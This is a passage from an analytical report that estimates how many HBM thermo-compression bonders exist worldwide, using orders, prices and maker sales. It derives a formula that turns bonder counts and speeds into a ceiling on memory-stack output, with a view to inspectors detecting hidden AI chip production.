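The best evidence on price comes from large orders. In June 2026 Hanmi disclosed that SK hynix had ordered 44.2 billion won of its TC Bonder 4.5 Griffin machines for HBM4. *Hanmi Semiconductor wins 44.2 billion won HBM4 bonder order* (Hong, 2026) reports that industry watchers estimated the order at 14 or 15 machines by assuming a price of about 3 billion won each. TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Places 44.2bn Won TC Bonder Order with Hanmi* (2026) relays the same estimate from another Korean newspaper.

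Unnamed sources told the Korean trade publication The Elec that SK hynix ordered seven machines from ASMPT in November 2025, each with two bond heads and costing about 4 billion won. TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Places HBM4 TC Bonder Order With ASMPT* (2025) gives the total as roughly 30 billion won, which is seven times that price, rounded up.

The dollar figures below use the exchange rate implied by TechInsights' numbers, about 1,478 won to the dollar.

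| Date | Machine | Price | In dollars | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Advanced TC bonder, no particular maker | n/a | $1.25 million | Analyst's estimate (Patel) |
| May 2025 | Hanmi, for SK hynix | About 3 billion won | $2.0 million | Industry estimate (Hong) |
| November 2025 | ASMPT, two heads | About 4 billion won | $2.7 million | Unnamed sources (TrendForce, from The Elec) |
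| June 2026 | Hanmi TC Bonder 4.5 Griffin | About 3 billion won | $2.0 million | Industry estimate (Hong) |

The apparent price rise of 60% or more since 2022 may reflect differences between the machines being compared. Patel was writing mainly about machines for logic chips, and he warned that his figure varied widely with accuracy, speed and features. The number of bond heads also matters. ASMPT's machine costs about $1.35 million per head, so if Patel's typical tool had one head, the price per head has barely changed.

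Hanmi seems to have raised its prices in 2025. The Elec reported an increase of 25% to 28% for SK hynix in April, during the dispute over Hanwha. If 3 billion won is the price after that increase, the same machine cost about 2.4 billion won before it. The price appears to have stayed level between the orders of May 2025 and June 2026, though people in the industry may just have used the same round number both times.

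According to TrendForce, Hanmi's chairman, Kwak Dong-shin, said that hybrid bonders cost more than 10 billion won each, over twice as much as Hanmi's TC bonders. This is consistent with a TC bonder price of 3 billion won, but also with 4 billion.

### From sales to machines

TechInsights' figures give Hanmi 366 billion won in HBM bonder sales for the first nine months of 2025, a 71.2% share, which implies a total market of about 514 billion won. At 3 billion won a machine, that is roughly 170 machines sold, about 120 of them by Hanmi.

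Reported orders make Hanmi's number believable. According to Wang, Micron ordered around 50 machines early in 2025 and was considering 20 to 30 more for the second half of the year. SK hynix ordered about 15 in May. Together these account for between half and four-fifths of the 120, and some of the rest were probably ordered in 2024.

The price per machine is the largest source of error. At 2.4 billion won each, the same sales would mean about 215 machines, and at 4 billion won about 130. Using a single average price also ignores differences between customers. The Elec suggested that Micron's film process needs more expensive equipment than SK hynix's. If so, Micron received fewer machines for the same spending.

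Some of the revenue may not come from new machines. Hanmi began charging SK hynix in 2025 for maintenance that used to be free, and if TechInsights counted service, spare parts and upgrades, the estimate is too high. SEMES, as a subsidiary, may charge its parent less than the market price, in which case the same revenue would represent more machines.

Timing can distort the figures for a single quarter or year. Hanmi said it had to defer revenue on some equipment from the third quarter of 2026 to the fourth, so a machine may be in a customer's factory before it appears in the accounts. Such delays mostly cancel out over several years.

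Adding up the orders that companies disclose misses the smaller ones. When Hanmi won a 2026 order for processor-packaging machines from a Taiwanese chip manufacturer, it revealed neither the customer's name nor the amount. According to *한미반도체, 대만 파운드리 기업에 패키징 장비 대량 공급…양산 라인 확보* (이, 2026), people in the industry guessed that the order was just below the size at which Hanmi would have had to disclose it. An HBM maker could buy bonders in batches of that size without any of them appearing in public filings.

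### How many exist today

The same method gives a rough total for the machines built since the boom began in 2024, if we also assume that HBM bonders stayed at 74% of Hanmi's sales and that their price stayed at 3 billion won. Hanmi's sales for the second quarter of 2026 are a forecast by Sangsangin Securities, quoted by Hong.

| Period | Hanmi's total sales | HBM bonders at 74% | Machines at 3 billion won |
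|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 558.9 billion won | 414 billion won | 138 |
| 2025 | 576.7 billion won | 427 billion won | 142 |
| January to September 2026 | About 460 billion won | 340 billion won | 113 |

Hanmi therefore sold about 390 machines. If its share of the market was 71.2% throughout, all makers together sold about 550. Machines sold before 2024 add to this total, including about 33 that SEMES sold in 2023 if the price then was the same as today's.

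A reasonable guess is therefore that the world has around 600 HBM bonders in autumn 2026, though the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 450 to 800. The low end assumes a price of 4 billion won per machine. The high end assumes a price of 2.4 billion won and that SEMES met its 2024 target, which would have meant over 80 machines that year instead of the 25 or so that its later share implies.

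Sales to Hanmi's customers provide a partial check on the estimate of 390 machines. Hanmi says it has sold SK hynix about 600 billion won of bonders and other equipment over ten years (박, 2026, *한미반도체, 3분기 영업익 34% 증가…SK하이닉스 감사패도*), enough to buy 200 machines at 3 billion won each. Micron bought "dozens" in 2024, then about 50, and perhaps 20 to 30 after that. The two companies account for roughly 300 machines, leaving about 90 for Micron's later purchases, buyers in China and others. The estimate could be somewhat high, since Hanmi now sells more equipment for packaging processors and the 74% share may no longer hold, but it is unlikely to be wrong by a factor of three.

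These totals will soon be out of date. TechInsights expects the market to grow by about 13% a year until 2030. If it grows at that rate from roughly $400 million in 2025 and prices don't change, makers will sell about 1,400 more HBM bonders between 2026 and 2030, around three times as many as existed at the end of 2025. If the forecast is even roughly right, most of the machines in use in 2030 will have been sold after 2025.

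### ASMPT's 500 machines

ASMPT is the only maker here with a public count of the TC bonders it has supplied. Its *Semiconductor and Packaging Technology Leader Extends Leadership in Advanced Packaging* (2021) announced the company's 250th in February 2021. By December 2025, ASMPT reported more than 500 in use, which it called the largest number of any maker. This is an average increase of at least 50 a year.

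This figure covers bonders of every kind, not only those used for HBM. If each machine cost 4 billion won, ASMPT's share of the HBM market in early 2025 comes to only about seven machines in nine months. Most of its 500 must therefore be at companies that package processors and other logic chips, where ASMPT built its reputation. Recent orders follow the same pattern. In July 2026 packaging firms ordered more than 50 machines for attaching processors to their substrates, according to ASMPT (2026), while memory makers' purchases depended on their HBM4 schedules.

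Adding ASMPT's machines to the estimate for HBM gives a world total of well over 1,000 TC bonders, not counting those that Besi, K&S and the Japanese makers have sold for logic, so perhaps half of all TC bonders are stacking memory. A register of only the machines sold for HBM would be much smaller, but inspectors would have to be sure that the others could not be used for HBM too.

### What the factories could make

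Hanmi could build far more machines than it sells. When it opened its sixth factory in 2024, the company said it could make 22 bonders a month, or 264 a year, and planned to reach 35 a month, or 420 a year, in 2025 (*'HBM Boom' Equipment Sales Surge... Hanmi Semiconductor Targets 1.2 Trillion KRW Sales*, The Asia Business Daily, 2024). Its sales suggest that it delivered only about 142 HBM bonders in 2025, a third of its planned capacity.

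The plan matched a sales forecast that proved much too high. Hanmi aimed for 1.2 trillion won in 2025, equal to 400 machines at 3 billion won each, and sold less than half of that. Its target for 2026 was 2 trillion won, but Sangsangin Securities now expects 785 billion. In March 2026 Kwak predicted sales of more than 250 billion won a quarter from the second quarter, but third-quarter sales were 181 billion.

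Production capacity sets an upper limit on the number of machines built that doesn't depend on prices. If Hanmi had built 22 machines a month in the second half of 2024 and 35 a month from then until September 2026, it would have built about 870. That is more than twice the number estimated from its sales, so inspectors with only the capacity figures would have to allow for hundreds of machines that probably don't exist.

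*Hanmi Semiconductor speeds up HBM tool output and plants US flag* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Hanmi was trying to raise output quickly and warned that demand could exceed supply from 2027. This is hard to reconcile with a factory working at a third of its planned capacity. Hanmi may never have reached 35 machines a month, or the newer models may take longer to build. Hanmi also benefits if worry about a shortage leads customers to order early. Its seventh factory, due to open in the first half of 2027, will make hybrid bonders, so it will not add to the number of TC bonders.

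Spare capacity also lets makers fill a large order quickly. At 35 machines a month, Hanmi could build 100 bonders in about three months, enough to enlarge the world's fleet of HBM bonders by a sixth. If makers reported their sales to a register only once a year, an increase of that size could go unrecorded for many months.

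## From a number of machines to a ceiling on stacks

Inspectors can turn a count of bonders into a ceiling with one line of arithmetic. The number of machines, multiplied by their speed and working hours, gives the number of dies they can place in a year. Dividing by the number of dies in a stack gives the number of stacks:

**stacks per year = N × r × T × Y ÷ L**

- N is the number of machines.
- r is the number of dies one machine places in an hour.
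- T is the number of hours a year that a machine spends placing dies.
- Y is the share of stacks that work.
- L is the number of DRAM dies in a stack. The base dies sit in an uncut wafer and need no placing, so L is 12 for a 12-high stack.

Two of these terms have natural limits, since a year has 8,760 hours and Y cannot exceed 1. The number of machines comes from the count, and the stack height is a design choice. Speed is the hardest term to estimate, because published values range from 300 to 6,000 dies an hour.

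### Working hours and failed stacks

The examples below assume 7,000 productive hours a year, or 80% of the total, because memory makers do not appear to publish how much of the time their bonders run. The remaining time, about 73 days, allows for maintenance, breakdowns and changes of tools and materials. On Besi's machine, for instance, wafers change automatically but an operator swaps the pick-and-place tools by hand. Using all 8,760 hours would rule out any chance that the assumed hours are too low, and would raise every result by a quarter.

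The ceiling uses a Y of 1. An estimate of real output needs a lower value, because small losses at each layer compound. With a 99% chance of success at each layer, Y for a 12-high stack is 0.99 to the twelfth power, or about 0.89. Patel and colleagues give 87% for this case, which is slightly too low. If the chance of success at each layer were 95%, 54% of 12-high stacks would survive, and if it were 99.9%, nearly 99% would.

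Y should include only the losses that happen once stacking has begun, because a die that fails its test before stacking uses no bonder time. Patel and colleagues think HBM makers lose more on the wafer than in stacking, so an overall yield such as SK hynix's 70% may be too low for Y.

The formula also assumes that every failed stack wastes twelve placements, which slightly underestimates output. K&S's bonders can check for cracked dies and measure each die's position after bonding, so a factory could abandon some stacks at the first bad layer. With a 99% chance of success per layer, a good 12-high stack would require an average of 12.8 placements if the machine caught every fault immediately, or 13.5 if the factory found faults only at the end. Catching every fault immediately would therefore raise the effective value of Y from about 0.89 to about 0.94.

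### How fast a bonder works

A machine with h bond heads that each spend c seconds on a die places 3,600 × h ÷ c dies an hour.

Early bonders were slow because they took so long to heat and cool. In 2014, Colosimo, Clauberg and colleagues wrote in *High Productivity Thermo-Compression Flip Chip Bonding* that the machines then on the market needed 7 to 15 seconds for each temperature cycle. They put the industry's usual rate at 300 to 400 dies an hour for a two-head machine, or 18 to 24 seconds per die for each head. The team worked for K&S, which was introducing a faster bonder and had a reason to understate the speed of competing machines.

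The same engineers calculated how fast the process could run. A head that heats at 200 °C a second and cools at 100 °C a second can go from 180 °C to 260 °C and back in 1.2 seconds. They allowed another 1.2 seconds for the machine's movements. At 2.4 seconds per die, two heads can place 3,000 dies an hour, or slightly more if they do some of their cooling while moving.

Real processes fall short of this, mainly because the head has to be cooler than 180 °C when it collects the next die. Film melts or sticks if the head is much above 80 °C, and with flux the limit is about 100 °C. Dipping a die in flux adds 0.4 seconds, and film may need extra time under heat to flow and harden. Colosimo and colleagues claimed that their machine bonds 1,000 to 2,000 dies an hour in real processes.

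K&S then found a way to avoid some of the cooling. *TCB Process Options to Achieve the Lowest Cost* (2016), a company slide deck, shows that heating and cooling took 71% of the cycle in one film process. New handling methods let the head pick up film-covered dies at 150 °C instead of 80 °C, which raised the rate of a two-headed machine from 1,236 dies an hour to 1,726, a 40% increase.

The slides also list a "sprint" rate for the two-headed machine of 3,000 dies an hour in 2015, with 3,500 planned for the end of 2016. These rates help explain Strothmann's estimate, as summarized by Garrou, that tacking could raise the rate of a film process for four-die stacks from 1,700 to 3,500. Strothmann was probably describing the same kind of machine, making full bonds with the 150 °C handover at the lower rate and running near its top speed at the higher rate while a separate press did the slow heating.

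| Date | Machine and process | Dies an hour | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Typical TC bonder, two heads | 300–400 | Vendor's account of the industry (Colosimo and colleagues) |
| 2014 | K&S bonder, various processes | 1,000–2,000 | Vendor claim (Colosimo and colleagues) |
| 2016 | K&S bonder, two heads, full bond through film | 1,236–1,726 | Vendor claim (*TCB Process Options to Achieve the Lowest Cost*) |
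| About 2018 | Tacking through film, 4-high stacks | 3,500 | Vendor estimate (Garrou) |
| 2022 | Advanced TC bonder, no particular maker | 500–1,000 | Analyst's estimate (Patel) |
| 2026 | SEMES TRONIX-T for HBM, process not stated | Up to 6,000 | Trade-fair figure (권) |

Speed figures from before 2022 are too old to use for a modern machine. The analyst's estimate for 2022 is lower than the speed K&S claimed six years earlier, perhaps because factories run machines more cautiously than vendors do in demonstrations. The same analyst estimates that an ordinary flip-chip placer handles 3,000 to 10,000 dies an hour.

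The SEMES figure is the newest and the only one in the table for a current HBM machine. 권 reported it from a Korean trade fair in October 2026 but did not give the number of heads or say whether the machine completes each bond. If the TRONIX-T has two heads, each spends 1.2 seconds on a die. K&S's 2016 machine needed nearly that long for its movements alone, so a two-headed TRONIX-T would almost certainly be tacking. With four heads, each would have 2.4 seconds, the shortest time that Colosimo and colleagues thought possible for a full bond. At the speeds K&S reached in 2016, a full bond through film would require seven to ten heads. The machine could also have much faster heaters than those of 2016.

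Speeds for other current machines are hard to find. Eitan promises that ASMPT's next bond heads will heat and cool faster, but gives no rate, and Hanmi does not appear to publish one for its TC Bonder 4.

Inspectors in a declared factory could measure the speed themselves. K&S's slides describe a timing model that predicts the rate for a customer's process before the first run, and machine logs that show where actual performance differs from the prediction. For bonders anywhere else, the highest credible speed is 6,000 an hour for now, unless SEMES can show that the figure depends on something a hidden factory could not have.

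### Ten machines for a year

Ten bonders that each run for 7,000 hours and place 1,000 dies an hour make 70 million placements, enough for about 5.8 million 12-high stacks if every stack works. The table repeats the calculation at other speeds. Its last column shows how long one machine would take to build 50,000 stacks, the memory for a hidden data centre of about 10,000 H100s.

| Dies an hour | Ten machines, stacks a year | Machines for one million stacks a year | Time for one machine to make 50,000 stacks |
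|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.75 million | 5.7 | 2,000 hours |
| 1,000 | 5.8 million | 1.7 | 600 hours |
| 3,500 | 20 million | 0.5 | 171 hours |
| 6,000 | 35 million | 0.3 | 100 hours |

The ceiling for ten machines varies by a factor of twenty, entirely because of their speed. Most of that range reflects differences in the work the machines do. The lowest row describes a 2014 machine making full bonds, and the row for 3,500 describes one that only tacks dies.

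Tacked stacks are not finished, so the two highest rows probably depend on other equipment. At 3,500 dies an hour each, ten bonders produce about 2,900 tacked stacks an hour, or 49 a minute. If the factory has too few presses to finish them at that pace, the presses set the ceiling and the bonders are idle part of the time.

A laboratory study suggests that the second step need not hold up the first. In *A High Throughput Two-Stage Die-to-Wafer Thermal Compression Bonding Scheme*, Sahoo, Ren and Iyer (2023) bonded dies 2 mm across to a wafer, copper to copper. Their earlier method took at least 30 seconds per die. In the new one, the bonder tacked each die lightly in place in 10 seconds, and the whole wafer then spent an hour under heat and pressure in a vacuum. Spread over 2,500 dies, that hour added about 1.4 seconds each, for a total of roughly 11.5 seconds per die, or just over 300 dies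 an hour. The team thought further work on the tacking step could raise this to 1,100 an hour.

Tacking 2,500 dies at that speed takes nearly seven hours, so a furnace that holds one wafer could keep up with about seven bonders. One that holds several wafers could serve many more. These were small dies in a single layer, joined without solder, and a press for HBM stacks may be much slower. But inspectors cannot assume that a state is short of presses if they have not counted them.

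### The smallest fleet that matters

Rearranging the formula gives the number of machines needed for a given output. One million 12-high stacks take 12 million placements. A bonder that places 300 dies an hour makes 2.1 million placements a year, so the job takes about six bonders. At 1,000 dies an hour, two are enough, and at 3,500, one could do it in half a year if the presses could match that rate.

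These numbers are small compared with what bonder factories can produce. Hanmi's sixth factory could make 22 bonders a month when it opened, so six machines would take it about eight days.

A count has to be nearly perfect to be useful. At 1,000 dies an hour, each overlooked machine adds about 583,000 stacks a year to the ceiling. A hidden data centre of 100,000 H100s, the top of Koopmanschap and Barten's range, would need less memory than that. Overlooking 1% of the world's roughly 600 HBM bonders would raise the ceiling by 3.5 million stacks a year. Estimates from sales revenue put that fleet anywhere between 450 and 800, which is far too rough, so inspectors would have to account for every machine individually.

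The exact bonding speed matters less for whether a state could secretly build 50,000 stacks. A machine bonding 300 dies an hour would take less than four months of ordinary operation, and one bonding 6,000 an hour would take a few days. Either could finish within a year, so even one bonder matters.

A hidden bonder would still need supplies. Making 50,000 12-high stacks takes 600,000 working memory dies, already thinned and fitted with through-silicon vias, as well as base dies, moulding and testing. Because the formula calculates a ceiling, it assumes that none of these limits production.

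### Why heads are a better unit than machines

Bonders with different numbers of heads can differ greatly in output. In its catalogue, DKSH advertises "Quadruple (4x) productivity" for Hanmi's four-headed models, while the ASMPT bonders that SK hynix ordered in 2025 have two heads each. Ten machines listed in a register could therefore have twenty heads or forty.

K&S's film process places 1,726 dies an hour with two heads, or 863 per head. At that rate per head, ten single-headed machines could build about 5 million 12-high stacks a year, ten two-headed machines about 10 million, and ten four-headed machines about 20 million. Inspectors who knew only the number of machines would have to assume that every machine had four heads, or more if any maker offers them.

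Counting heads works better because heating and cooling take most of the time in a full bond, and each head does them for one die at a time. The formula needs only a small change:

**stacks per year = H × q × T × Y ÷ L**

Here H is the number of heads and q is the number of dies one head places in an hour. Because q is a rate per head, these times per die are directly comparable: the 18 to 24 seconds a head typically took in 2014, the 4.2 seconds implied by K&S's best film process, and the possible 2.4 seconds of a four-headed TRONIX-T.

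Output may not rise quite in proportion to the number of heads. In K&S's design, the wafer or substrate moves along one axis while the heads move along the others, so one head may sometimes have to wait for another. Ignoring those waits makes the calculated ceiling slightly too high, which is the safe direction for an inspector. But tacking weakens the case for counting heads, because the head no longer spends most of its time heating and cooling. The machine's other movements then matter more, so a register would need the tested speed of the whole machine as well as the number of heads.

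### Upgrades

A faster head can raise the ceiling even if the number of machines stays the same. Between its 2015 and 2016 specifications, K&S raised the heating rate from 200 to 350 °C a second and the cooling rate from 100 to 150 °C a second. For a film process that moves between 80 °C and 280 °C, this cuts the minimum heating and cooling time from 3 seconds to 1.9. The machine's sprint rate rose by only 17%, so the benefit depends heavily on the process.

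Software and handling can have a similar effect. K&S raised output by 40% by changing the temperature at which the head picks up each die. If an inspector set r to the speed measured when a machine was registered, the ceiling could soon be too low. A safer value would include the best upgrade the maker offers for that model, whether or not the owner has bought it.

### Taller and shorter stacks

The ceiling falls as stacks get taller. At 1,000 dies an hour, the ten machines could build 5.8 million 12-high stacks but only about 4.4 million 16-high ones. Upper layers may also take longer to bond than lower ones, and Besi's machine lets the operator set a separate bonding recipe for each layer. A ceiling should therefore use the fastest layer's bonding time for every layer.

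The total amount of memory does not fall, however, because the machines still place 70 million dies. HBM4 allows up to 16 layers and raises the capacity of a die from 24 to 32 gigabits, according to Evertiq's *Hanmi Semiconductor launches TC Bonder 4 for HBM4* (2025). The table shows how both changes affect the output of the ten machines.

| Stack | Capacity of one stack | Stacks a year | Total memory |
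|---|---|---|---|
| 4-high, 24-gigabit dies | 12 gigabytes | 17.5 million | 210 million gigabytes |
| 12-high, 24-gigabit dies | 36 gigabytes | 5.8 million | 210 million gigabytes |
| 16-high, 32-gigabit dies | 64 gigabytes | 4.4 million | 280 million gigabytes |

The third row has a quarter fewer stacks than the second but a third more total memory. An agreement that limited only the number of stacks would therefore let a state produce more memory by building taller stacks.

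A state could also build shorter stacks. The HBM4 standard permits stacks of as few as four dies, as Eitan notes, and ten machines could make three times as many of those as of 12-high stacks. Each stack has its own full set of data lines, so short stacks provide more bandwidth for the same number of dies, though they take up more room beside the processor. The number of dies placed in a year is a steadier measure than the number of stacks, because it does not depend on the stack height the producer chooses. Inspectors could convert it into stacks or gigabytes for whichever product concerned them.

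Above some stack height, the formula may no longer apply to TC bonders. In September 2025, TrendForce reported that the major HBM makers planned to use hybrid bonding for 20-high HBM5. The same formula would give a ceiling on those stacks if it used the number of hybrid bonders and their placement rate.

### Rework

Factories can repair some faulty stacks, which affects an estimate differently from a ceiling. If a factory removes a bad die and bonds another in its place, it saves the stack but uses an extra placement. An estimate should therefore use a higher Y and slightly fewer placements for new stacks. Remelting a weak joint in an oven would save a stack without using the bonder again.

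Neither kind of repair can push output above the ceiling, because every finished 12-high stack needs at least twelve placements and the ceiling already assumes that no placements fail. For the same reason, a better process can't exceed the ceiling just by reducing failures. Eitan says that ASMPT's plasma treatment reduces rework and scrap. That would bring a factory's real output closer to its ceiling, but would raise the ceiling only if the bonder also placed dies faster.

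## Testing the ceiling against known production

Rough figures for the bonder counts and output of SK hynix, Samsung and Micron provide a useful test of the ceiling. In 2025 SK hynix made about 170,000 to 290,000 12-high stacks for each bonder it owned. At the fastest published speed, 6,000 dies an hour, the formula gives a ceiling of 3.5 million per bonder, 12 to 21 times as many. Samsung and Micron probably made fewer stacks per bonder than SK hynix did.

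None of the three companies publishes how many bonders it has or how many stacks it makes. The estimates below come from reported orders, wafer counts and revenue, and some could be wrong by a factor of two.

### SK hynix's machines

In December 2025 SK hynix was using about fifty TC bonders for HBM4, roughly half of them from ASMPT, according to TrendForce. Most of its fleet was older. In about a year up to June 2024, it ordered 358.7 billion won of Hanmi bonders, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor, HBM TC Bonder SK Hynix Cumulative Orders 358.7 Billion Won* (2024). Where no source gives the number of machines in an order, the table estimates it by dividing the order's value by a price per machine, which is 2.4 to 3 billion won for the early Hanmi orders and 3 billion won for Hanwha's.

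| Date of order | Maker | Value | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 to June 2024 | Hanmi | 358.7 billion won | 120–150 |
| October 2024 | ASMPT | n/a | About 30 |
| March 2025 | Hanwha Semitech | 21 billion won | About 7 |
| May 2025 | Hanmi | 42.8 billion won | About 15 |
| November 2025 | ASMPT | About 30 billion won | 7 |
| June 2026 | Hanmi | 44.2 billion won | 14–15 |

The figure of 30 ASMPT machines comes from DIGITIMES, and the value of Hanwha's first contract comes from The Asia Business Daily's *Supplied to SK Hynix HBM Lines*. Hanwha may have delivered more than seven machines. 고 (2026), in *한화세미텍, 김진우 신임 대표 내정*, credits Hanwha's push into HBM bonders with sales of more than 90 billion won in 2025, enough for 30 machines. That is hard to reconcile with TechInsights' ranking, which left about 24 billion won for all the smaller makers in the first nine months, unless most of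 Hanwha's sales came in the fourth quarter or included other equipment.

SK hynix therefore had about 180 to 230 bonders at the end of 2025, plus any that it bought before mid-2023 or in orders too small to attract attention. TrendForce reported that the Hanwha machines among them were all idle. Patel and colleagues wrote that the 2024 ASMPT batch did not work for 12-high HBM3E, but SK hynix said the batch helped get that product into mass production.

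The same December report forecast that SK hynix would order about 100 more bonders in March 2026, but no public report appears to confirm that it did. Hanmi's June order, due for delivery by 2 September according to Hong, covered only a fraction of that number. ASMPT or Hanwha may have received some of the rest, but SK hynix had reasons to wait. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) reported in June that delays in qualifying SK hynix's HBM4 with customers had led the company to cut its planned shipments and move production capacity to ordinary memory.

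### Micron's and Samsung's machines

Micron's reported orders from Hanmi in 2024 and 2025 total roughly 100 machines, including 20 to 30 that Micron was only considering. The largest order Wang described, for about 50 machines, is consistent with Hanmi's accounts. Hanmi's sales in the first quarter of 2025 were about 148 billion won, and TrendForce relayed an estimate that nearly 90% of that came from abroad, with Micron a main buyer. Those overseas sales are enough for up to 44 machines in three months.

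Micron also owns bonders from Shinkawa. It turned to Hanmi as a second supplier because Shinkawa was busy with a larger customer, according to TrendForce's *ASMPT Reportedly Provided Demo TC Bonder to Micron for HBM Production* (2024). The number of Shinkawa machines is not public, but if it was a few dozen at most, Micron had perhaps 100 to 150 bonders in total at the end of 2025.

Samsung's fleet is the hardest to estimate. According to the same TrendForce report, SEMES delivered nearly 100 bonders in the year to June 2024. If its revenue for those twelve months was halfway between its 2023 sales and its 2024 target, it earned about 175 billion won, or about 1.75 billion won per machine, well below Hanmi's price. If SEMES charges its parent that little, dividing its revenue by 3 billion won would undercount its machines by about 40%.

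Samsung also has older machines from Toray and Shinkawa. According to The Asia Business Daily's *'Behind the HBM Competition, Their Own War'... TC Bonder Equipment Companies Clash*, both had supplied Samsung with more bonders than SEMES had until shortly before the 2024 expansion. A fleet of 150 would cover the known SEMES deliveries and a few dozen Japanese machines. If SEMES met its 2024 target and the Japanese makers had supplied 100 machines, the fleet could be as large as 350.

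These ranges add up to between 430 and 730 bonders at the end of 2025. The estimate from sales revenue is about 440 for the same date, near the bottom of that range. Cheap SEMES machines and older Japanese ones could account for the difference.

### From wafers and gigabits to stacks

Analysts usually report HBM production as the number of memory wafers a company processes each month. For SK hynix, that number converts to stacks as follows.

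1. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes that a stack measures 11 mm by 11 mm and that the outer 3 mm of a 300 mm wafer is unusable. By area alone, about 560 dies of that size would fit, and leaving out the incomplete ones at the edge reduces this to about 500.
2. In October 2025 SK hynix could make through-silicon vias in 150,000 wafers a month, according to TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2025). A year at that rate gives 900 million dies.
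3. At the 70% yield that Reuters reported, 630 million of those dies end up in working stacks.
4. With twelve dies in each, that makes about 52 million stacks.

The wafer figure looks reasonable. SK hynix devoted about 30% of its DRAM capacity to HBM in 2025, according to TrendForce. Its total capacity in mid-2026 was around 550,000 wafers a month, so at that share HBM would take about 165,000.

TrendForce's *Micron Reportedly to Add 60K HBM Wafers/M, Reaching 100K by Year-End* (2026) gives a figure of 40,000 to 50,000 wafers a month for Micron in 2025. The same calculation gives 14 to 17.5 million stacks, if Micron's yield was also 70%.

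Samsung's memory shipments give a more direct estimate of its output. weirdquery's *Samsung, SK hynix dramatically scaling up HBM production to meet rising demand* (2026), a repost of a news report, cites a KB Securities analyst who expected Samsung to ship 11.2 billion gigabits of HBM in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. At 288 gigabits per 12-high stack of 24-gigabit dies, that is about 39 million stacks in 2026 and 13 million in 2025. In The Asia Business Daily's *Applying 4nm Process to HBM4, Wafer Evaluation Underway* (2026), Samsung's head of memory development also spoke of more than tripling production.

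Such figures need checking before use. gmt8press' *Samsung Electronics' HBM shipments in 2026 are expected to exceed 100 billion* (2026) overstates the figure tenfold in its headline, but its text gives just over 10 billion gigabits. The headline figure would mean nearly 350 million stacks, several times what all three companies made in 2025.

Samsung's figures also let us check the wafer method, because both kinds of figure exist for the company. In September 2026 it was processing about 150,000 HBM wafers a month, and its HBM4 yield had risen from around 60% to nearly 80% in six months. A year of production at that rate, with a 70% yield, would give about 15 billion gigabits, a third more than the KB Securities forecast. Part of the difference may be finished inventory or wafers not yet made into stacks, and production was probably lower earlier in the year. Applying the same correction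 to the other two companies would reduce SK hynix's output to about 39 million stacks and the low estimate for Micron to about 10 million.

With or without this correction, SK hynix's calculated share of the three companies' combined output is about 63%. SK hynix says Counterpoint put the company's share of HBM shipments at 62% in the second quarter of 2025.

Revenue projections fit less well. In May 2025, S&P Global (2025) projected HBM sales for the year of $20.7 billion at SK hynix, $9.0 billion at Samsung and $6.6 billion at Micron. These figures imply a price of $400 to $530 per stack at SK hynix but nearly $700 at Samsung, if Samsung made 13 million stacks. Samsung may have sold less than S&P expected, or made more stacks. At $530 each, $9.0 billion would correspond to 17 million stacks.

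### Output per machine

A machine-year is one bonder owned for one year, whether or not it runs. The table divides each company's 2025 output by its fleet at the end of that year, pairing the lowest output with the largest fleet and the highest output with the smallest. The last column divides the dies in working stacks by 7,000 hours so that the results can be compared with published machine speeds.

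| Company | 12-high stacks, 2025 | Bonders | Stacks per machine-year | Average dies an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | 39–52 million | 180–230 | 170,000–290,000 | 290–500 |
| Micron | 10–17.5 million | 100–150 | 70,000–175,000 | 120–300 |
| Samsung | 13 million | 150–350 | 37,000–87,000 | 60–150 |

SK hynix's investment plans imply a similar figure. The 100 bonders it was expected to order were for HBM4, to go with new memory capacity at its M15X plant. According to TrendForce, the plant was due to start at 40,000 wafers a month and reach about 80,000 in 2027. If every wafer went into HBM and those 100 bonders did all the stacking, each would need to place 240 to 480 good dies an hour at a 70% yield. If SK hynix expected each bonder to place 6,000 dies an hour, it would need fewer than ten for this work.

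In theory, 18 to 24 bonders running at 6,000 dies an hour could have matched the three companies' entire output in 2025. The companies owned at least 430 bonders, which gives a ceiling of 1.5 billion stacks at that speed, but they made 62 to 83 million.

The gap matters less for a small secret factory. Even at SK hynix's average pace, one bonder could make 50,000 stacks in two to three and a half months, enough memory for about 10,000 H100s.

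### Why the ceiling is so much higher

Most of the gap comes from basing the ceiling on the fastest machine. The 6,000-an-hour SEMES bonder is too new to have been typical of the machines in use in 2025. Patel's 2022 range of 500 to 1,000 dies an hour is probably closer. At 1,000 dies an hour, the ceiling falls to 583,000 stacks per machine-year, and SK hynix reached between 29% and 50% of that. At 500 dies an hour, it reached between 58% and nearly all of the ceiling.

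The available data cannot show which of these is right, because a slow machine that runs all year and a fast one that is idle half the time can produce the same average output.

Growth also lowers the average. Epoch AI estimates that the HBM market grew from $6.5 billion in the first quarter of 2025 to $11.2 billion in the fourth. A company expanding that fast buys bonders before it needs them, and a machine that arrived in November counts in the table as if it had been there since January. This probably affects Micron most, because it ordered so many of its machines that year. Micron's film process is also slower per die than SK hynix's.

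The table also treats every stack as 12-high. If some were 8-high, the companies made more stacks than it shows from the same number of dies. The difference may grow, since Samsung and SK hynix planned to ship more 8-high HBM4 to Nvidia in the second half of 2026. The hourly averages are mostly unaffected because they count dies, but they leave out dies in failed stacks, so they somewhat understate how busy the machines were.

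Replacing the theoretical ceiling with one of these observed rates would be unsafe, because a manufacturer can increase its output per machine. To triple its output in 2026 without doing so, Samsung would have needed 300 to 700 new bonders. All the bonder makers together sold only about 160 in the first nine months of that year, by the estimate from sales revenue. If Samsung's output grew as forecast, most of the increase must therefore have come from using its machines better. A limit set at its 2025 average rate would then have been too low within a year, even without hidden machines or cheating.

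### What limits HBM production

Memory makers have a strong reason to own spare bonders, because losing production to a shortage would cost them far more than buying extra machines. SK hynix's projected HBM revenue for 2025 is $90 million to $115 million per bonder in its fleet, and a new bonder costs about $2 million.

In 2025, HBM supply was limited mostly by things other than bonders. Epoch AI found that supply was extremely tight in the second half of the year, yet SK hynix had idle Hanwha bonders and Samsung was using little of its capacity. Samsung had capacity for 170,000 wafers a month at the start of 2026, and its 2025 shipments amounted to only 15% of the dies that this capacity could have supplied before yield losses. In October 2025, TrendForce named yield and customers' approval of products (certification) as the main limits on supply, though it also described expanding packaging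 and testing capacity as critical.

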